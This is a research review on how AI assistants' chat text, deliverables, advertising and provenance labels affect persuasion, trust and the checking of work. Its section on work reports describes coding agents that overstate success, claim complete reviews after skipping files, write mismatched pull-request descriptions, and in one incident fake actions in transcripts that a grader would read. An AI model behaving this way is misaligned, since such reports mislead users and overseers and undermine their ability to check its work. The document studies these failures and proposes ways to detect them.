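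With a panel, designers can also choose how the text appears. Zhou and colleagues' writing tool seemed less humanlike when its text appeared almost instantly, so showing the finished summary all at once might do more than the border around it to make the assistant seem less humanlike.

Only rewording can remove the apologies, praise and offers from the chat, or the "we" and the unrequested advice from the summary. But some of the words that make an assistant seem human also help people catch its mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person doubt made people agree with the AI less often. Participants in the rewriting study often deleted expressions of doubt, because doubt suggested a mind, and they cut information nobody had asked for. Either reason could lead someone to delete the assistant's remark that "I could not find the survey behind it."

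Citing sources avoids this conflict. Participants sometimes added sources to make a reply sound less like a personal opinion, and in the experiment with Theta, sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers. A link to the trade magazine would therefore help the analyst check the 8 percent figure without making the assistant seem more human.

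## Does separation expose persuasion or leave it hidden in the deliverable?

Separation would probably leave much hidden persuasion in place. In experiments on political opinions, the number of claims an assistant makes seems to matter more than whether it makes them in a conversation, and a document can contain as many claims as a chat. Writing tools with a built-in slant have also shifted people's views without any conversation. Separation looks more useful for advertising, where a company can keep paid content out of the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same reply persuades people less when its conversational part is separated from the work.

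### Conversation and written messages

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message from the model. On a 100-point scale, conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further than the message for GPT-4o (41 percent more) and 3.6 points further for GPT-4.5 (52 percent more). A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed about 40 percent of the original change.

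Two other studies give reasons to doubt that an argument becomes less persuasive when it moves from the chat to a document. We would expect that drop if conversation itself made the difference.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to argue with Americans about immigration in one experiment and schools in another, with 3,681 participants in total. Apart from the control groups, everyone received arguments against their own position. These came as a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. The treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the six-turn argument was no more persuasive than the generic message.

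The team had enough participants to detect a difference of about 2 points, so they would probably have detected an advantage as large as the one in the British experiments. But the American messages had less than half the effect of the British ones. A chat that was 41 percent more persuasive than a 3-point message would have an advantage of only about 1.2 points, which these experiments could easily have missed.

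Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared three ways of moving people toward the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. The 838 American participants chatted with GPT-4o, chatted with a person who could earn a bonus for changing their opinion, or read a list of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders could draw on the same list. Each method reduced polarization by about 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of that reduction might have happened anyway, but that would not explain the methods' similar results.

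People enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither feeling predicted who changed their mind once Walter controlled for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source. These are correlations, but they suggest that a pleasant conversation is not enough to persuade people.

### The number of claims

The British conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people who chatted probably saw far more material than people who read 200 words. That comparison changed both the format and the amount of information. Walter used the same arguments in all three methods and found no advantage for conversation.

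Other results from Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that information matters most. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of these claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. In the American experiments, the interview that offered no new information was often the least persuasive treatment.

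A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and varied the length and speed of the models' replies. The unrestricted models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly. A restricted version wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds, roughly matching the debaters. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, but the restricted version made about 12 checkable claims instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. The unrestricted models beat debaters who had practiced against the AI, while the restricted version tied with them.

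Participants also rated the restricted version as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, although it persuaded them less. Making an assistant seem less human may therefore do little to make it less persuasive.

The restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the smaller number of claims may not explain the whole drop. The restricted version still moved opinions by almost 10 points with a third of the claims. None of these studies tested whether the 37 claims from a typical chat would be as persuasive in a document. Some readers would skim the document, and readers could not get replies to their objections. Still, a designer has little reason to expect an argument to lose most of its persuasive effect in a side panel.

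A document might make claims easier to check, because they stay in one place. People seem to need help with checking. In the debating study, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (r = 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the earlier British experiments, only 62 percent of claims by a version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A market report full of figures could therefore be more convincing but less reliable than a short one, wherever it appears on the screen.

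### Influence through agreement

An assistant can also influence people by taking their side, while making few or no factual claims. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the critical one. In a second experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and the difference was about 1 point. In both experiments, supportive replies made people less willing to apologize or make amends.

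In the first experiment, the researchers also wrote the replies in either a humanlike or a machine-like style. The effect did not depend on the style, so removing friendly phrases from the conversation would probably not prevent it.

Separation might help a little here. If a user asks the assistant to write an email to her brother after an argument with him, a box around the draft shows that "you were right to be upset" is the assistant's comment, not part of the email. But she may not recognize the comment as influence. Participants trusted the supportive AI more and rated its replies as better, and people have little reason to be suspicious of an assistant that agrees with them. The draft could also take her side by leaving out an apology, and the box would not reveal that omission.

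### Writing with a slanted assistant

Autocomplete has no greeting, explanation or chat panel, so it can influence writers only through the text it suggests. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues had 1,506 people write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favoring one side.

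*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used an AI assistant slanted toward one opinion were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that opinion as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterward that they held it. The assistant's suggestions appeared in gray, so writers could see which words came from it before accepting them. This didn't prevent the shift, but the study didn't test suggestions without the gray coloring, so it can't show whether the coloring reduced the effect.

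Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, extended the work to 2,582 people in two experiments. The final version appeared in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved toward the assistant's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterward. Most did not realize the suggestions were biased.

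The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that neither warning prevented the shift. The suggestions also had more effect than arguments that people only read. The researchers explain that people in effect wrote the biased views themselves, and expressing a view can change what a person believes.

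*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. Writers who used an opinionated assistant spent less effort searching their memory for ideas and more judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who rejects a weak sentence may feel in control of the text, even though what she was thinking about came from the assistant.

These findings matter for products that invite people to write with an assistant, such as ChatGPT's Pages or an assistant in Word. Editing a slanted draft might influence the user more than reading it, because she has to put its argument in her own words. This possibility goes beyond the evidence, since the experiments tested short suggestions in people's own opinion pieces. Editing a finished market report on canned coffee is a different task, and the user may have no strong opinion on the subject for the report to change.

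### Labels that name an AI as the author

Lawmakers have proposed labels on AI-generated text partly because they fear mass persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a message from GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message, but some were told that an expert AI model had generated it, some that a human policy expert had written it, and some were told nothing about the author.

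The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6 percent believed the label, but opinions in that group changed about as much as in the group with no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

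A label can change what people believe about the author without changing their reasons for accepting the argument. If a message gives evidence that importing medicines would lower prices, a reader who finds the evidence convincing can still find it convincing after learning that a model wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues suggest this may be why labels didn't make their messages less persuasive, since the messages relied on facts and logic. The team had corrected any factual errors, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people resist false claims. A label reading "expert AI model" may also reassure people more than a plain "AI-generated".

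Labels seem to matter more when the origin of the content is part of the evidence. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images slightly reduced belief in the claims the images implied (by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations). A photograph supports a claim largely because a camera recorded the event, and learning that a model made the picture removes that support. The 8 percent in the market summary may be more like the photograph than the argument, because the director can't work out from logic whether sales rose by 8 percent and has to rely on where the number came from.

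Other studies of text give mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is can therefore differ from its effect on their opinions.

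In health communication, an AI label can weaken messages that are true, and a label that lowers trust in true and false messages alike does not help people tell them apart. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. In a study of 554 people, talking with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but reduced it more when people thought they were talking with a human.

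The label would add little for the analyst, who knows she is using an assistant. Her director might learn something new from it, but he still would not know whether the summary favors one company.

### Advertisements beside answers

Advertising is a third kind of content that must be kept separate from the conversation and the deliverable. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules for the Free and Go plans, the only ones with ads. Ads are labeled, appear below a response, and run on a separate system from the chat model. Advertisers can't alter or rank ChatGPT's answers, and ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss it. OpenAI does not accept political ads, and it keeps all ads away from conversations about politics, personal health and mental health.

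OpenAI's *Ad policies* also forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functions or voice closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product. An ad that opened with "Happy to help with this" in ChatGPT's style might break this rule.

OpenAI uses the current conversation to choose an ad, but the ad isn't supposed to affect the answer. If the analyst were on the Free plan, her request for a market summary could trigger an ad for a coffee brand. Under OpenAI's rules, the ad would stay out of the summary, and the brand could not pay to be described more favorably in it.

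OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The user sees a set of product pictures, which disappear when her image is ready. The ad is labeled and separate from the image she asked for, but it appears while she is watching for that image.

These rules affect a lot of people. By October 2026, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

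In September 2026, OpenAI began testing a format that relies more on the advertising label. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which let a user click on an ad and talk with a business-sponsored AI agent. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that these chats are clearly labeled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversation. Within the sponsored chat, though, the user is asking questions of a system that a seller pays for.

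### Advertisements woven into answers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens without such a separation. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated one in five of the books it retrieved as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

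Afterward, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. They then calculated what share of the books each person named were actually sponsored, counting anyone who had noticed no bias as zero. The detection score is the average of these shares.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
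| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to a chatbot made no significant difference unless the chatbot had instructions to sell. Similarly, in the political experiments, the content seemed to matter more than the conversation.

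The labels and warning may have helped a little. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also tested the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, which makes the comparison imperfect. The low detection score is hard to interpret because some people may not have counted openly labeled promotion as bias.

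Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book, probably in part because much of the persuasion concerned the other books. The chatbot added caveats to unsponsored books or described them in a few flat phrases, and these two techniques predicted people's choices better than anything else it did. Readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot has undersold the book beside it. However, the chatbot chose its techniques case by case, so the study can't prove that these two caused the choices.

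A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and most participants later gave theirs up for a dollar. People might be more careful when choosing a mortgage. But most of those who wanted to keep the book still wanted it after the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping commercial goals out of the system that makes recommendations, which is what OpenAI promises for ordinary ChatGPT answers. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labeled chatbot in the experiment, although users choose to click on the ad and can go back to ChatGPT for a second opinion. If they treat the label as readers in the experiment did, many will still take the agent's advice.

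### When the document looks neutral

Readers could be less suspicious of a report in an even tone than of a chatbot that calls one brand "an absolute delight". The study of Polish health texts provides some evidence against this worry, because people found false claims least credible in articles. But those readers were judging false statements, and the canned-coffee summary could mislead by leaving out the strongest competitor even if every sentence in it is true.

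The closest evidence on a neutral tone comes from the chatbot that tried to hide its sales pitch. It praised sponsored books less openly and gave the others fuller descriptions. Compared with the open sales pitch, the detection score fell by almost half and people chose sponsored books less often, though still far more often than with neutral descriptions. If documents work the same way, a neutral style would make persuasion weaker but harder to notice.

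A notice about persuasion would therefore have to describe the slant, since "AI-generated" only identifies the author. "This text may be biased" is not much better, because the reader still has to work out which side it favors and what it omits. For the market summary, a more useful notice might be "This page covers one brand in six sentences and its largest competitor in one." The reader could check that against the page and ask for the missing material.

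When someone requests an argument, the notice could state the request, for example, "Written to argue for a three-story limit on buildings." The user knows that the essay doesn't necessarily give the assistant's own view, but a later reader might not. If a business has paid for favorable treatment, the notice should name the business and mention any effect the payment had on how the text describes competitors.

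The assistant can't always write such a notice itself. An assistant instructed to hide a sales pitch would presumably hide it in the notice too, and a model whose slant comes from its training may have no record of it. Software outside the model could report sponsorships and the developer's instructions, and Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of those instructions and the model's behavior. Omissions are harder to detect automatically, because someone has to decide what a fair summary should include.

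The director would see the notice only if it were in the document, as with the caveat about the 8 percent. Even then, putting notices on some documents could make those without them look neutral.

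## Does the assistant's commentary describe the deliverable accurately?

The assistant's commentary often describes the deliverable inaccurately, at least when the work is long. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers about real work. In 37 percent of them, at least one claim contradicted the record of the work or went beyond it. Separation can make such errors more harmful, because the user gets a short account in the chat and a long piece of work somewhere else.

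### How a short message stands in for a long document

Suppose the analyst asks for a forty-page report on canned coffee instead of a single page. The assistant puts the report in a panel and writes in the chat, "The report covers 12 countries. I checked every figure against its source, and growth is strongest in Poland."

She can read the message in ten seconds, but the report would take her an hour or more. She checks that the message answers her request and sounds plausible, perhaps scrolls through the report to see that it looks finished, and forwards it. If the assistant opened only half of the sources, she can't tell from the message alone. She would have to compare it with the report or with a record of what the assistant did.

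Programmers are in this position every day. A coding agent may change dozens of files and finish with a short report that ends "all tests pass". In "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and barely review the code, that report may be their main reason for accepting the work. Another agent may later use the same report to resume the task, so if the first reader misses a false claim, it may never be checked again.

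### Overstated completion

The false claims Yang and colleagues found often accompanied real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, and the proposal the developer cared about had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check applied to the previous version. A developer who confirmed that the tests had passed, or that the service was healthy, would still have been misled.

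The team sorted by type 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated success. Users needed a median of three further messages to deal with a challenged claim. Subtler errors are probably underrepresented because the sample includes only errors that users noticed.

The 37 percent comes from a separate random sample and doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But a report with one bad claim counts the same as a report with many, and 62 of the 162 faulty reports had only one.

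Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave twelve models long review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
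|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew to keep looking. Agents missed defects in files they never opened. The false claims didn't cause those misses, but they took away the user's reason to open the files herself.

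These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers made the tasks long because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Telling agents to divide the work among subagents (helper agents they could start themselves) increased the number of files read. But for every model, at least 83 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

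The circumstances of a task also affect how accurately an agent reports its work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent when researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The agents may have treated handing over a step as finishing it.

### What the developers' own tests found

AI companies now test for this and publish the results in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes asking models to summarize transcripts of coding work with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. Anthropic chose transcripts in which an earlier model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did far better, though slightly worse than Opus 4.8.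 Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers the training process. On tasks shared by several models, 0.18 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes ended with a final report that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6. The classifier used to detect these contradictions flagged only clear-cut cases, so it will have missed others.

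Those low rates are hard to reconcile with the file reviews, where Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 74 percent of the runs in which it had skipped files. One likely reason is that a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, whereas an unopened file leaves no sign that it was skipped. If so, improvements in reporting visible failures may not extend to reporting skipped work.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding. In a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that count covers every kind of misbehavior, not only overclaiming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these newest Claude models clearer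 communicators, but a clearer report isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Pull requests that do not match their descriptions

When a coding agent opens a pull request, it usually writes the description too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 of these descriptions against the code. Forty percent of the score depended on whether the kinds of file the description mentioned had changed. The rest was split equally between whether the description's length suited the size of the change and whether its language suited the type of task. Only 1.7 percent of pull requests scored low enough to count as a serious mismatch.

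That is far from 37 percent, mostly because the two teams measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared individual claims with the record of the work. A description with one false sentence about the right files could easily pass Gong and colleagues' test. Their score also missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a sample they checked by hand.

The team also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45 percent, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. In another 22 percent, it left out significant changes. Omissions are harder to catch from the description because there is no claim to check.

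Maintainers accepted 28 percent of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, of which maintainers accepted only 3 percent. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62 percent and 82 percent. The gap may not be entirely a penalty for bad descriptions, because some of the mismatched pull requests were probably just unfinished. The researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

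The difference remained significant when the team controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers of these popular open-source projects evidently did not trust every description. We can't tell from the study whether the descriptions discouraged them or the code was also worse.

### Summaries that lose the qualifications

A summary can report every number correctly and still overstate the document's conclusions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries for physicians. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion, meaning one that extends a finding beyond what the study covered. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The models tested, which included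 GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may overgeneralize less.

Human authors produce a milder version of the same problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. The result suggests that an assistant with access only to the abstract may start from an overconfident account of the findings.

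This weakens the case for relying on caveats in the deliverable. The forty-page report may include the caveat about the 8 percent rise in sales, but if the assistant leaves it out of the chat message and the analyst reads nothing else, she will repeat the number without it.

### What people open and read

Searches found no study that logged how often people opened a document or a set of code changes after an assistant summarized it. The closest research is on code review, where reading the change is the reviewer's job.

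Reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) began with the pull request's title and description, formed expectations about the code, and then checked the code against those expectations. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites interviews at Microsoft that found some developers read the description carefully while others went straight to a changed file. The description may also affect which files people review first. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 45 percent of reviewers did not review files in alphabetical order, often starting instead with large changes, tests or files connected to the description. A reviewer who follows the description is likely to notice if a promised change is missing, but may never reach a change the description omits.

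The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) gave reviewers AI-written code along with the prompt that produced it. They typically read the prompt first, then went back and forth between it and the code, looking for discrepancies. The prompt records what someone wanted, so it gave them an independent standard. An agent's account of its own work can't be an independent standard, because the agent may have made the same mistake in the account as in the work.

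*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. If experienced developers take that shortcut, an analyst reviewing forty pages on a deadline probably will too, but nobody has measured this.

### Links, change views and test results

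Linking each claim to the passage it describes makes the comparison quicker. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links between phrases in an AI summary and passages in the source. Readers answered questions faster and more accurately with the links, especially when the summary contained made-up information. The test used one kind of source and a narrow kind of question. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) presents an interface that splits each sentence into separate claims and shows where the evidence for each one appears across a collection of documents.

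Links help less with omissions, because a caveat left out of the summary has no phrase to link from. Software could instead mark the parts of the report that the summary doesn't cover.

Reviewers can already check a coding agent's description against the diff, but standard methods can produce confusing diffs (*Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences*, 2024). In *Rasoi*, Sahni (2026) gave 12 developers a visualization of how an agent had restructured their own projects. Over a week, the visualization helped them see whether changes stayed within the request and notice restructuring they had not expected. The study was small, and its findings concern what developers noticed, not how many errors they caught.

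A diff also omits how the agent produced the change. Fan (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave AI reviewers the record of an agent's work in addition to the diff. Across four ways of presenting the record, the reviewers found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems. Human reviewers might gain less, since they have less patience for long logs.

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, showing the developer the full test output would have removed the need for the agent's interpretation. The agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line doesn't show whether the check found errors, and a later check did find one. But real results can also mislead. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the plugin then froze in the real program.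 Yang and colleagues therefore propose that each claim include the version and conditions the agent tested and what remains unchecked. They have not tested whether this changes readers' decisions.

A second model can also check the report. It needs the record of the work as well, because confident closing messages sway AI judges, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim with the record. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with only a one-sentence instruction caught 60 percent. The checker is accurate enough to direct a reader's attention, though it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

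### Why a computed description is more dependable

A diff depends only on the two versions of a file, so a line the agent didn't change can't show up as changed, no matter what the agent planned or believed. Faulty software could produce a wrong diff, but engineers could reproduce the fault and fix it.

A model writes its description from everything in its context, including the request, its plan, failed attempts and the finished work. It can describe a change it planned but didn't make, since it doesn't have to check the file again before writing. The description also goes out of date if the model keeps editing, whereas software can instantly recompute a diff.

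The price is that software can establish only fairly simple facts:

| What the assistant might write | What software can show | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed only the login page." | Every changed file and line | Whether the changes are right |
| "All tests pass." | The full results and the version tested | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| "I read all the sources." | Which pages the assistant opened, and how much of each | Whether it understood them |
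| "Every figure has a source." | Which figures have links | Whether the source supports the figure |

The model still has to explain why it made a change or what a trend might mean. An interface could show the computed facts beside that explanation so that users can see which statements came from the model.

The software also has to keep its records where the agent can't alter them. Smyth and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions.

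For the forty-page report, the panel might show "19 of 41 sources opened; 17 figures without a link" next to the assistant's claim that it had checked everything. The analyst would know the claim was false before reading a page, and she could start with those 17 figures. But a count of opened sources could still overstate how much the assistant checked. In 18 percent of the reviews where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the text, so the panel should also show how much of each source the assistant read.

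## What happens once the deliverable leaves the chat?

When someone copies a deliverable out of the chat, it usually loses its panel, its colored marks and the caveats around it. EU law now requires AI companies to mark generated text so that software can recognize it, but readers can't see most of these marks, and editing weakens them. Even an intact mark shows only that an AI system was probably involved. The director who receives the canned-coffee summary still wouldn't learn that the assistant had flagged the 8 percent as doubtful.

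### What survives copying

Suppose the summary is in a panel, with the 8 percent in red and a margin note linking to the trade magazine, while the caveat about the missing survey is in the chat. The copy button leaves the caveat behind. What happens to the rest depends on where the analyst puts the text:

| Destination | What usually survives | What usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, such as a simple email | Words, punctuation, and web addresses written out in full | Color, boxes, margin notes, and the addresses behind clickable words |
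| Word-processor file | Headings, tables and links, plus margin comments if the assistant worked in the file itself | The chat, and the comments too if someone later saves a clean PDF |
| Web page | Text, links and any label the publisher adds | Margin comments, and often hidden data that the publishing software doesn't recognize |
| Code repository | The code, its comments, and the message saved with each change | The chat, and for anyone who copies a single file, the messages and the pull-request description as well |

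A caveat written into the text can remain in all four places, but a red mark may be lost the first time someone pastes the text. Programmers have an advantage because a comment saying that a function works only in Node.js stays beside the function when someone copies the file.

People may also copy the summary several more times. If the director pastes the growth sentence into a slide, he may leave behind a footnote at the bottom of the original page, and he may cut even a caveat within the sentence to fit the slide.

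### Chatbot phrases in published research

People also copy the assistant's conversational text along with the deliverable. In 2024 the journal Surfaces and Interfaces published a paper on lithium batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analyzed 500 suspected cases from Academ-AI, a collection of research papers identified mostly by chatbot phrases like this one.

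The cases seemed to appear in journals with higher citation scores and publication fees, and those journals should be able to afford careful editing. But more people might report such a phrase in a widely read journal, so the pattern may partly reflect where people look.

A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence that nobody read that passage carefully, because the authors, the reviewers and the publisher's staff all had a chance to delete it. The phrase is much weaker evidence about the rest of the paper, because a chemist who did the experiments herself and asked a chatbot to polish her English could leave the same phrase behind as someone who generated the whole article.

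The collection also can't show how common undeclared AI use is. Glynn thinks the 500 cases are probably a small fraction, and a phrase search misses any paper whose author deleted the greeting. Publishers broadly agree that authors must declare their use of AI, but *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) concludes that journals' policies have not stopped the growth of AI-assisted writing.

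Readers also discover AI use through these slips, as Dawn's readers did. An interface that keeps greetings and offers out of the copied text will remove that evidence without making anyone read the text more carefully. As separation improves, readers will have a greater need for some other sign that AI was involved.

### Signed records and plain text

A provenance mark is a visible label or machine-readable signal showing that content came from an AI system. One kind is a Content Credential, a signed record that follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

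C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how software makes a provenance record for a file. The software writes statements about the file, called assertions, bundles them into a claim, and adds a digital signature. Together these form a manifest. The manifest normally includes a code calculated from the file's content, so checking software can tell if someone has changed the content without making a new record. The signature shows who vouched for the record, but not whether the file's contents are true.

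Images and videos have room for such a record inside the file. Plain text is only a row of characters, which makes the job harder. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, supports the three methods in version 2.4 of the standard:

- **Web pages:** the record goes in part of the page's code that browsers don't display, or the page links to it.
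- **Structured text:** the record goes in a comment or a header. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, another library, does this for Python, JavaScript, SQL and other languages, so a programmer who opened the file would see a block of encoded data.
- **Unstructured text:** software turns the record into invisible characters and adds them to the text.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell a program how to display the character before them, for example as a black heart or a red one. The library's maintainers say the characters persist when people copy and paste the text. But according to the Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text*, the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors. A program that cleans up stray characters could reasonably delete these selectors.

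Copying only part of the text causes problems even when the characters survive. If the director copies only the sentence about growth, he will probably leave the record behind. If he does include it, the record will no longer match the text. C2PA also lets companies keep records in a separate repository, which suits formats that can't hold them, but a reader then needs a way to find the record for the paragraph she is reading.

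Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives PNG and JPEG images as examples of files with Content Credentials. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's credential, but converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it stays with the text when someone pastes it elsewhere.

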